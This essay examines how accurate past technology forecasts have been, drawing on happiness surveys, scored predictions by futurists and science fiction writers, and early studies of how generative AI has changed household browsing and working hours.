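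1964 happiness on the 1959 scale = 6.81 × 6.58 ÷ (5.92 + 0.12) = 7.42

Reported happiness rose by 0.23 points over those five years, and the corrected rise was 0.84. A forecast of a one-point gain would therefore have a realised share of 0.23 or 0.84, depending on which figure is right. Repeating the correction up to 2008 puts American happiness at 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, about two and a half times its starting level. If the whole ladder instead shifted upwards without stretching, happiness roughly doubled.

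This depends on whether people remember how they felt. Respondents of nearly every age and country say their past was worse than their present, perhaps only because they believe that life improves. A two-week test would not detect the effect of that belief over five years. Prati and Senik checked their assumption by asking 557 people in Britain about past income, and found the same average error after one year as after two. But income is easier to remember than satisfaction. They still found a rise in happiness when they assumed memory errors up to five times as large. They don't claim that happiness doubled, and think the truth lies between their corrected line and the flat one.

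When asked directly, about 42 percent of Americans surveyed said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, 38 percent said it was unchanged and 20 percent said it had fallen.

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, tested for a stretched happiness scale without relying on people's memories. If the scale has stretched, an event that does the same harm should lower people's scores by fewer points than it used to, just as an object measures fewer units on a stretched ruler. In German data with about 650,000 observations from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five events, including unemployment and the death of a spouse, fell by about 35 percent. Harrison calculates that actual happiness could be up to 50 percent higher than reported. However, the events themselves may have become less painful. He allowed for people's ages and for how common each event was,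 but some changes in what it means to lose a job or a partner can't be measured.

A different test by Harrison points the other way. In *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, he reasoned that if people had come to use a stricter scale, low scores should predict less well who leaves a job or a partner, but he found that the link had not weakened. Readers objected that leaving had become easier and that a stretched scale could strengthen or weaken the link. Harrison accepted that his result was only weak evidence against an upward shift of the scale.

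A flat average happiness score can hide large changes in people's lives. The strongest evidence is from Ukraine, where the average ladder score was about the same in 2023, after the Russian invasion, as in 2018. Few people would infer that the war had done no harm. Adaptation, or a change in who remained to answer the survey, may explain part of the result, but if the score can be the same after an invasion, it can also stay the same when a technology such as the dishwasher improves daily life.

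### Why people expect to feel more than they do

Forecasters also tend to overrate how much any single change will affect people's feelings. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a tenure decision. On a 7-point scale, they expected about 5.9 if they got tenure and 3.4 if they didn't. Former assistant professors who had been through the decision reported about 5.2 and 4.7, so the real gap was about a fifth of the expected one. The forecasters and the former assistant professors were different people, and those denied tenure may have recovered by finding other jobs, which is part of what the forecasters overlooked.

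David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found a similar error about places. In 1998 they surveyed about 2,000 students in southern California and the Midwest. Some rated their own lives, and others guessed how a similar student in one of the regions would answer. Students in both regions expected Californians to be happier, mainly because of the climate. Californians did like their weather more, but overall life satisfaction was the same in both regions. A difference seems important when people are asked to think about it, but those who live with it rarely do.

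A forecast about a new technology directs attention in the same way. A reader who pictures an electric home thinks about the laundry and forgets the children, the job and the marriage, which a washing machine changes little. Wilson's team showed that this error shrinks when people think about the rest of their lives. Students who first listed what else they would be doing in the days after a football match made less extreme predictions of how the result would make them feel.

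Part of the gap between predicted and reported feelings comes from how the questions are worded. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that people asked to predict their feelings after an election often answer how they will feel about the election, while the later survey asks how they feel in general. When both questions were about the event, students accurately predicted their feelings about an election and an exam grade. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies had worded both questions alike and still found the error. Odermatt and Stutzer, whose work Prati and Senik discuss, also found it in a large German panel when people predicted their own life satisfaction after major events. Changes in how people used the satisfaction scale could not fully explain the error.

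The objection matters for judging old forecasts. A woman who said in 1925 that an electric iron would delight her could have been right, even if her rating of her life never changed.

### What people would not give up

American life expectancy at birth rose from about 68 years in 1950 to 78 in 2008, while happiness stayed flat. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven estimates "happy life years" by multiplying life expectancy by average satisfaction, as a share of the maximum. With satisfaction fixed at 6.6 out of 10, the figure rises from about 45 to 51. Consumer gadgets contributed little to that increase, since much of it came from medicine and public health.

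Economists have also tried to value technologies by asking how much money people would need to give them up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered Americans a choice between keeping an online service and losing it in return for a stated sum, which they varied from person to person. The median is the sum at which half of people would accept. For a year without the service, the medians in 2017 were:

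| Service | Median payment needed for a year without it |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Online maps | $3,648 |
| Social media | $322 |

Most of these choices were hypothetical. For Facebook, the researchers made some people carry out their choice, and the median user wanted about $48 to give up the site for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

These sums show that people value the services far more than their price, which is usually zero, but the sums don't measure happiness. People in 1985 didn't feel $17,530 a year poorer for lacking a search engine. The sums come from asking people about losing something that their work and friendships now depend on, while everyone else keeps it. Facebook users wanted money to leave, but those whom researchers paid to leave felt slightly better on average.

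In an experiment published in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues showed how much other people's behaviour matters. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others stayed. They then asked how much each would need to be paid, or would pay, for the other participants at their university to leave too.

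| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Active users made worse off by the product's existence | 64% | 48% |

Quitting TikTok by themselves was therefore worth $87 less to average users than quitting along with everyone else. Students without accounts would also have paid for others to quit, an average of $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Standard valuations count the $59 as a benefit of TikTok, although much of it is the value of avoiding being left out.

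The study covered only students, two apps and four weeks, and people may misjudge how they would feel without an app, as they misjudge other changes. Its result can't be extended to maps or refrigerators, which are useful whether or not one's friends have them. The telephone and the car are harder to classify. Once shops and doctors had moved to suit drivers, a rural family without a car was worse off than before cars existed, so its desire for a car would have reflected that loss as well as the pleasure of driving.

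### What a flat line can rule out

A flat national average is good evidence against forecasts of very large changes in how people rate their lives. If television had made Americans as sad as its harshest critics feared, or appliances had made them as content as advertisers promised, the average ladder score should have moved by a point or more unless something else offset the change. Scores can move by nearly that much, as they have among under-25s in four English-speaking countries, whose ratings have fallen by almost a point since 2006–2010. Slate Star Codex's *Things Probably Matter* also reports that American women were generally happier than men in 1970 but later became less happy than men.

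The American ladder surveys were too small to reliably detect smaller effects. They usually questioned between 1,000 and 1,600 people, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. An effect as small as that of leaving Facebook for six weeks, 0.06 standard deviations, would be 0.12 points on the ladder, and two such surveys would usually miss it. Survey averages also differ by much more than that. Easterlin cites an average of 6.2 for 1963, while the series assembled by Prati and Senik has 6.81 for 1964, and Americans are unlikely to have become that much happier in a year.

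Flat average happiness is even weaker evidence about any single technology, because several arrived together. Television may have reduced the evenings Americans spent with friends in the same years that antibiotics spared them months of nursing sick children. Even if neither had a lasting effect on average happiness, the forecasts about evenings and illness could still have been right. Edison's forecast that electricity would end drudgery has to be tested with pedometers and diaries, since washing machines could have made one day a week much easier for millions of women without changing average happiness by a tenth of a point.

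## How often past forecasters were right

Famous forecasts, such as Edison's liberated housewife and Keynes's fifteen-hour work week, are a poor sample, so some researchers have collected dozens or hundreds of forecasts and counted how many came true. Most found that between a third and a half did, though one strict scorer judged only 3 percent of a popular futurist's forecasts correct, and another futurist has claimed 86 percent for his own. Forecasts of what a technology would do to people's lives came true less often than forecasts of the technology itself. But these counts don't reliably show whether forecasters exaggerate, because they treat forecasts of too much change and too little change as equally wrong.

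### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

Wise compared predictions that Americans made between 1890 and 1940 with what had happened by the mid-1970s. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. This count is generous, because predictions from 1890 had more than eighty years to come true and those only partly fulfilled could still count.

Experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than anyone else's. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the subject of the forecast was not related to it at all.

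Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. One plausible reason is that an effect depends both on the technology spreading and on people using it as expected. Suppose a new machine has a 60 percent chance of reaching most homes, and a prediction about how families will use it has a 50 percent chance of being right if it does. That prediction has only a 30 percent chance of coming true. Forecasters were right that electric washing machines would work and sell, but the hours spent on laundry also depended on how much clothing people decided to wash.

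Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. If forecasters' only fault were expecting too much change, predictions of no change should have been right far more often. The finding therefore counts against correcting forecasts by simply assuming less change than they predict.

The lack of a significant difference may reflect a small sample. People also rarely write that something will stay the same unless somebody else expects it to change, so published no-change predictions are mostly disputed ones, such as the *Literary Digest*'s claim that the car would never become as common as the bicycle. And counting fulfilled predictions doesn't measure the size of the changes, so it could still be right to expect smaller changes than forecasters predict, as it would have been for Keynes's working week.

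### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, allows a cleaner test because it lists 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that had not happened yet, 4 a wrong one, and 5 one that made the experts wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 met that standard.

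The test was stricter than it looks, because a forecast could fail even when seven of the eight experts thought it had come true. If those seven gave the innovation a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes. Among the worst were human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with below about 50 percent in each of the other fields, including transport, health and "lifestyle". He attributed the difference to the fact that by 1967 computers and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years, so a forecaster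 who simply extended those trends did well.

Looking back at the futurology of the 1960s, the economist John Kay (1998) argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that electronics is an extraordinary exception that has misled people into exaggerating how fast the world around them is changing. A steady trend in computer prices is a good basis for forecasting computers but a bad one for forecasting everything else. Kahn and Wiener's leisure scenarios greatly overstated the fall in working hours.

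Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that a responsible case could be made that every item on the list was very likely, and that they themselves probably accepted 90 to 95 percent of those judgements. Muehlhauser prefers a strong reading of this to a softer one, in which 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. His reason is that the book goes on to list 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". At the top of that range, the odds are five to one in favour, a probability of 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. The 100 innovations on the main list were supposed to be likelier than that, so at least 83 or so should have come true.

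Elsewhere Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which slightly weakens the charge of overconfidence. Even so, a reader in 1967 who halved the 90 to 95 percent figure would have been about right for the list as a whole, but would have badly underrated the forecasts about computers.

### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Sceptics had asked whether anyone's long-range predictions deserve attention, so Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, decided to study old ones. For a fair sample, he wanted people who thought seriously about the future but weren't famous for having been right about it. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction,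 Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their nonfiction.

Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and marked each prediction it found as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead, and its percentages leave out the ambiguous ones. The last column, which subtracts Arb's count of predictions about technology alone from the total, covers predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

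| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share right, all | Share right, technology alone | Share right, effects on economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 51% | 35% |

All three writers predicted technology more accurately than its effects, as Wise had found for an earlier period. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, but Clarke's is large enough to take seriously, and his accuracy differed least between the two.

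Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". Asimov impressed him most, because many of his correct predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, though he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein's correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as the absence of time travel. Of his 17 difficult predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong, only one was right. He also contradicted himself, predicting in one place that the common cold would be cured and in another that people would still be looking for a cure.

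Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for "fine". Gavin Leech of Arb was less favorable, and his *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022) rated the three writers as not great but not terrible.

Scorers also have to resist their own reactions. Leech recalls repeatedly smirking at a claim from the 1950s, then realising that it had come true under a different name. Two readers can also judge the same predictions very differently. In 1997 a critic named Rye called Heinlein's predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate, but *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions* goes through the same list and finds it on the whole "both bold and accurate". Scores can differ even on a shared scale. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score an Asimov article on Arb's scale. Of the ten predictions that both Arb and the model picked out, seven got the same score,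 and the model's marks were generally harsher.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Estimates of accuracy differ most for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were accurate. The figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about forecasting, put the accuracy at 7 percent after checking a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which had been cited in an article repeating the 86 percent claim.

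Both sides can look up the same facts, so a gap that wide comes mostly from how closely each side thinks an event must match the words of the prediction. For example, Clarke said in 1964 that, perhaps within fifty years, a person would be able to conduct business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Here are four ways to score that prediction.

| What the scorer requires | Verdict |
|---|---|
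| A person in Bali can hold a business call with London | Right |
| A person in Bali can do every part of the job as well as in London | Wrong for most jobs |
| Many people work far from the office by 2014 | Wrong, since Americans worked from home on fewer than 5 percent of paid days |
| Many people do so within 15 years either side of 2014 | Right, if working from home counts |

Arb marked the prediction correct, and Karnofsky agreed, assuming Clarke meant a business call. That judgment is reasonable, but it treats a forecast about how people would live as one about what equipment could do.

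In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Their experts deliberately counted a forecast as entirely true if any technologically developed country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or tried it in operation, even if it was not widely used. By this standard, overall accuracy was "quite high". The rule suits an army that wants to know what an enemy might be able to build. Applied to household technology, it would count forecasts of videotex as correct because the terminals worked, even though hardly any American households ended up using them.

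Luu's and Karnofsky's results differ partly because they scored different people. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent, but could not score several others because their predictions were too vague or too far ahead. Kurzweil assumed that nearly everything would improve exponentially. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years human lifespans would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu notes that American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year; the prediction was wrong under any fair scoring rule. Other scorers cited by Karnofsky found that about half of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true, but that false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

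Since nobody from the Wikipedia list did well, Luu added some people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 percent. Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subject deeply, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything. That contradicts Wise, who found no link between accuracy and specific expertise. Wise's result is safer to rely on, because Luu chose the successful forecasters believing they had done well, a bias he acknowledges.

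Luu's top score, 100 percent, went to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bet against other people's rash predictions. A high hit rate can therefore simply mean that the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser makes the same point with the forecast that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years, which anybody could get right.

### Which way the errors lean

A hit rate also leaves out how the other forecasts went wrong. Gartner's 2009 forecast of smartphone sales was too low, Wells's motorways came decades later than he expected, and Keynes overestimated how much the working week would shrink. Advertisers who promised that appliances would bring leisure were wrong about which part of life would change. Each of these would count as one miss. Two forecasters could both be right 45 percent of the time, but if one always overestimated change when wrong and the other always underestimated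 it, they should correct their next forecasts in opposite directions.

Lists of future inventions make it especially hard to see where forecasters understated change. A prediction such as "human hibernation by 2000" can be wrong only if the invention arrives late or never. If forecasters overlook something that later changes daily life, it isn't on the list, so nobody counts the omission as an error.

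Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, came closer to measuring direction by recording when each event happened. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and came from 16 documents by NASA, the United Nations and others. A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast's length before or after the due date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. Of the 435 forecasts that could be checked, 152 (35 percent) succeeded. For *The Year 2000*, 12 of 32 succeeded, a slightly lower share than Albright's panel had found.

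Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time. Those that relied on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time, though they all came from one 1964 report. Of all subjects, the economy had the lowest success rate, at 18 percent, compared with 37 percent for technology.

Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late, but this finding covers only events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts analyzed, 236 were for events that had occurred, on average about a year sooner than forecast. The other 187 were for events that had not occurred. Most of these forecasts were probably too bold, although a forecast that something will continue can also fail because that thing changes.

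The experts surveyed for the 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the research organisation RAND were too cautious about some developments and too optimistic about others. Mullins checked 58 of their forecasts more than fifty years later. Nineteen had come true, on average about six years sooner than the experts had expected, and the other 39 had not. Setting every date ten years later would have made the 19 forecasts less accurate, and most of the other 39 would still have been wrong.

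Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, found its results hard to learn from. He was not persuaded by its comparison with random guessing, which Mullins estimated would succeed 21 percent of the time. An earlier study by the same team, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts did. Mullins's later study found no such decline between ten-year forecasts and those looking more than twenty years ahead.

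### Amara's saying

In 1978 Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, said that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) pairs this with a similar line from the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who called it a modern maxim in 1965. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) argues that this happens because excited people lose sight of the mundane reasons a new technology changes little at first and overlook how its consequences compound.

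If Amara's saying holds, the realised share is below 1 in the early years and later rises above 1. Suppose a forecaster expects a new habit to spread to another 2 percent of people every year. It actually reaches 4 percent after ten years and then doubles every five years. The realised share is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 after ten years, 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4 after twenty and 64 ÷ 60 = 1.07 after thirty.

Amara didn't specify how long the short run is, so almost any error can be made to fit his saying. Licklider's version is easier to test because it contrasts one year with five or ten. By that standard, all the forecasts Mullins studied were long-run and should have been too timid, especially those that looked furthest ahead. But Mullins found no tendency for errors in either direction to grow with the length of the forecast, and 187 of the predicted events had not happened at all. Kurzweil's predictions went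 the opposite way from the saying, since they were about half right ten years out and much too bold twenty years out.

These counts are weak evidence about the long run, however, because they can't include effects that nobody forecast. Individual cases are mixed. Remote work fits the saying if one paid day in five counts as widespread, since its realised share rose from below 0.25 before the pandemic to 1.3 in 2026. Television doesn't fit, because the *New York Times* reporter of 1939 underestimated it from the start. The working week doesn't fit either, because the realised share of Keynes's forecast was still only 0.38 after eighty years.

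The hardest case to classify comes from Amara's own institute. Four years after he made the remark, it published its videotex forecast, which greatly overestimated the use of videotex itself. The forecast underestimated how many people would use the messaging, shopping and banking that videotex was meant to bring, though it expected them a few years too early, since most American adults were online by the mid-2000s.

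## What generative AI has changed in daily life so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request. In the four years since, forecasters have mostly underestimated what this software could do and how much money it would earn. Its effect on daily life is much harder to see. American time diaries for 2025 look much like those from before ChatGPT, and studies of workers conflict on whether AI shortens or lengthens the working week.

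### Forecasts that can already be checked

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by himself and others. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks that when they promised something within six months, it was best to expect it in six to 18.

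| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
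| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Economic output and employment | no large effect yet (most forecasters) | no large effect |

The first three rows measure capabilities and revenue, not daily life. A program that solves harder mathematics problems doesn't by itself change anyone's daily routine, and revenue measures what customers pay, not how they spend their time. Those three forecasts were also for the end of 2026, so Lehmann's rule of leaving out forecasts that have not come due would exclude them for a few more weeks. But the two test scores exceed their forecasts by so much that waiting will not change the result.

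The forecast about work tasks, due at the end of 2025, comes closest to daily life. The outcome was 5.7 against a forecast of 4, so the realised share measured from zero is about 1.4. It would be higher if measured from the level at the time of the forecast, since some workers were already using AI. The forecast covers use of AI, not working hours. The same forecasters expected too little of the technology but were right to expect little effect on the economy so soon.

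Forecasts about studying are harder to judge. In April 2023 Bill Gates said that within 18 months chatbots would be acting as teachers' aides, helping with reading and giving feedback on writing. He was roughly right about what pupils would use. Browsing records show that by 2024 American households were often opening ChatGPT alongside school websites and writing aids. The records can't show whether pupils read or wrote any better, which is presumably what parents cared about.

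### How many people use it, and for what

OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026). National surveys better show how common AI use is in particular countries. Most of the American figures below appear in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), and the Korean ones come from a survey by two Bank of Korea economists, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026).

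| Group | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American adults who had ever used ChatGPT | July 2023 | 18% |
| American adults who had ever used ChatGPT | February 2024 | 23% |
| American adults who had ever used ChatGPT | 2025 | 34% |
| Americans who had used generative AI outside work | August and November 2024 | 34% |
| Employed Americans who had used it at work | August and November 2024 | 26% |
| American workers who used it on the job | October 2025 | 25% |
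| Korean workers who had ever used it for work | May–June 2025 | 52% |
| Korean workers who had used it for work in the past week | May–June 2025 | 37% |

The two American figures for use at work, 26 and 25 percent, come from surveys with different questions, so they don't show that adoption stalled. In the October 2025 survey, people with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use AI at work as those with only a high school diploma, according to The Washington Times.

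OpenAI found that 69 percent of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work. An earlier study, which OpenAI published with outside economists in 2025, found that nearly 80 percent of ChatGPT conversations involved practical advice, looking things up or writing. Only about 2 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Wang and colleagues studied 222 university students, of whom 61 percent used chatbots at least four days a week and about 38 percent used them for around an hour or more a day. More than 80 percent often used them for practical purposes such as finding information, while about 7 percent often used them for company or emotional support. Chatbots are therefore mainly a tool for study and errands, even among the young. But if even a small percentage of 900 million people use them for company or emotional support, that could still be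 tens of millions of people.

### What adopters did on their home computers

Blank and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how generative AI has changed life at home. They used records from Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences. Households let Comscore's software log every website they visit on their own computers in return for rewards such as free programs. The records cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, but the main comparison uses 42,886 of them.

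By the end of 2024, about 16 percent of these households had used ChatGPT on a home computer, up from 9 percent a year earlier. The figure was 24 percent among young households and 11 percent among old ones. A simple comparison of adopters with everyone else would be misleading, because someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites.

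The researchers therefore looked for something that made households more likely to adopt but was unrelated to recent events in their lives. They used an AI model to list the five main activities on each of about 160,000 websites and judge whether ChatGPT could help with each activity. Facebook scored 0 out of 5 and Wikipedia scored 5. A household's exposure was the share of its browsing time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, spent on sites scoring 4 or 5. The average was about 11 percent. The AI model also sorted the sites into productive ones, such as shopping, schoolwork or job-hunting sites, and leisure ones, such as gaming or social media sites.

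More exposed households did adopt ChatGPT more often. Compared with a household of similar income, age and region, one with 2.7 times the exposure was 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Its leisure browsing also grew by 2.9 log points more between 2022 and 2024. (A log point is roughly 1 percent for small changes, but large numbers of them compound.) If the whole difference in leisure browsing came from the extra 1.9 percent of households that adopted, the effect on each of those households must have been much larger:

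effect of adopting = 2.9 log points ÷ 0.019 ≈ 150 log points

An increase of 150 log points multiplies a quantity by about 4.5. The same division for productive sites gives an effect close to zero. The table shows the small differences the researchers observed next to the large effects they inferred. The ranges in the last column are 95 percent confidence intervals implied by the published estimates.

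| Time on | Households one standard deviation more exposed | Estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure sites | 4% more | 4.5 times as much | 1.1 to 18 times |
| Productive sites | no difference | about the same | 0.4 to 2.8 times |
| All sites | 3% more | 3.5 times as much | 1.3 to 9.5 times |

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT let households finish productive tasks faster and spend the saved time on leisure. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, 80 percent of their browsing was on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used it. Adopters also spent a smaller share of their browsing on search engines and news and a larger share on games, which ChatGPT does little to help with.

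The headline figure is very uncertain. The increase in leisure browsing could be anywhere from about a tenth to eighteenfold. The finding that productive time was unchanged is just as uncertain, since the data also fit a fall of more than half or a near tripling. The shift in the mix of browsing is more certain. Among adopters, the leisure share rose by about 31 percentage points and the productive share fell by about 21.

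The explanation also doesn't account for where the time came from. If productive browsing stayed the same and leisure browsing grew 4.5 times, adopters' extra leisure didn't come from time saved on productive sites. Their total time on the home computer rose 3.5 times, so the extra hours must have come from something Comscore doesn't record, such as phones, television, work or sleep. An evening that moved from a phone to a laptop would count as new leisure in this study, even though the person had no more free time. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that they observe neither phones nor life offline.

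ChatGPT accounted for only 0.4 percent of all browsing in late 2024. If the 16 percent of households that had tried it browsed about as much as the others, they spent around 2.5 percent of their time online with it. That could still matter if each session replaced browsing that would have taken many times as long. In the researchers' example, two minutes with ChatGPT might replace 20 or 30 minutes of forums and videos about fixing a leaking tap. But productive browsing should then have fallen, unless households took on many more tasks.

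The method also assumes that, without ChatGPT, browsing would have changed in the same way in households with different exposure. Many of the highly exposed sites, such as Quizlet and Edgenuity, are for schoolwork, and the exposure measure dates from 2021, when the pandemic was still disrupting schools. Teenagers who did their schoolwork at home that year may have had more time for games by 2024 even without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of sites each household visited and found no sign that exposed households were already diverging in the year before ChatGPT's release. That makes the problem less likely, though one year is a short period for such a check.

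Even if the assumption holds, the estimate applies only to households that adopted ChatGPT because of their exposure, not to those that would have adopted it anyway or never would have. The households it covers are probably the ones for which ChatGPT was most useful.

The researchers also used a model of how households divide their time to estimate how much more efficient ChatGPT had made productive tasks. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 76 to 176 percent, larger than most workplace experiments have found. They suggest that people doing unfamiliar tasks at home have more to gain than specialists do. But the estimate depends on how quickly people tire of extra leisure and how much ChatGPT helps with leisure itself, and the browsing data aren't enough to determine either. Other values the researchers considered for these two factors give gains of about 30 percent, or even 1 to 2 percent.

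The 4 percent difference in leisure browsing between more and less exposed households is much closer to what the researchers observed. It suggests that generative AI has slightly increased leisure on home computers, and perhaps free time, but by much less than a factor of 4.5.

### Time saved at work

Employers can give a new tool to some workers and not others, which makes its effect on working time easier to measure. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports on office workers during the first year of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks studied spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31 percent drop. The average drop among everyone with access, including those who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours. Workers also finished documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change. The researchers concluded that people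 had changed the parts of their work they controlled themselves, but not those that required agreement with others. The length of the working week also depends on such agreement, so spending less time on email may not shorten it.

In May and June 2025, Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers to find out what they did with the time AI saved them. Workers chose their main tasks from a list, and those who used AI reported how it had changed the weekly time each task took and how much they produced. People who had used AI in the past week worked 3.8 percent less as a result, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4 percent, or about 34 minutes.

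Time savings varied widely. About half of users saved little or no time, while a small group saved more than 20 percent. The saving was 11.8 percent for problem-solving and data analysis, but a few tasks, including handling customer complaints, took longer. Less experienced workers saved more.

Workers who saved more time did not tend to produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Over a third of users reported that their output had fallen, in many cases because they were not yet used to the tools. Suh and Oh found that the share of work time users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. That is less than the total time saved, so some workers may also have left earlier or moved on to other work.

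People estimated these changes from memory, which is unreliable even for ordinary housework. Someone who likes a new tool may also exaggerate how much time it saves. But the reported direction of change is plausible. If a worker's boss still expects the same report on Friday, the easiest way to use a spare half-hour is to take it as free time without mentioning it.

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, reached the opposite conclusion using the American Time Use Survey from 2004 to 2023. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly working hours of people in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 hours relative to those at the 25th percentile. The more exposed workers also lost leisure time, mainly time spent relaxing, socialising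 and travelling rather than screen time.

AI may lengthen working hours for three reasons. It makes an hour of work more valuable, which encourages people to work longer. It makes workers easier to monitor. And workers with little bargaining power can't turn higher productivity into time off. Working hours grew more where workers or employers faced stronger competition, which fits the third reason.

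An increase of 3.75 hours a week is too large to be purely the result of workers using ChatGPT. The diaries end in 2023, and a July 2023 survey found that only 12 percent of employed Americans had used ChatGPT at work. Even if use was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, which is a generous assumption, each additional user would have had to work 15 more hours a week (3.75 ÷ 0.25) to raise the average by 3.75 hours. Employers might have demanded more from people who did not use AI, but they had little time to reorganise work around it.

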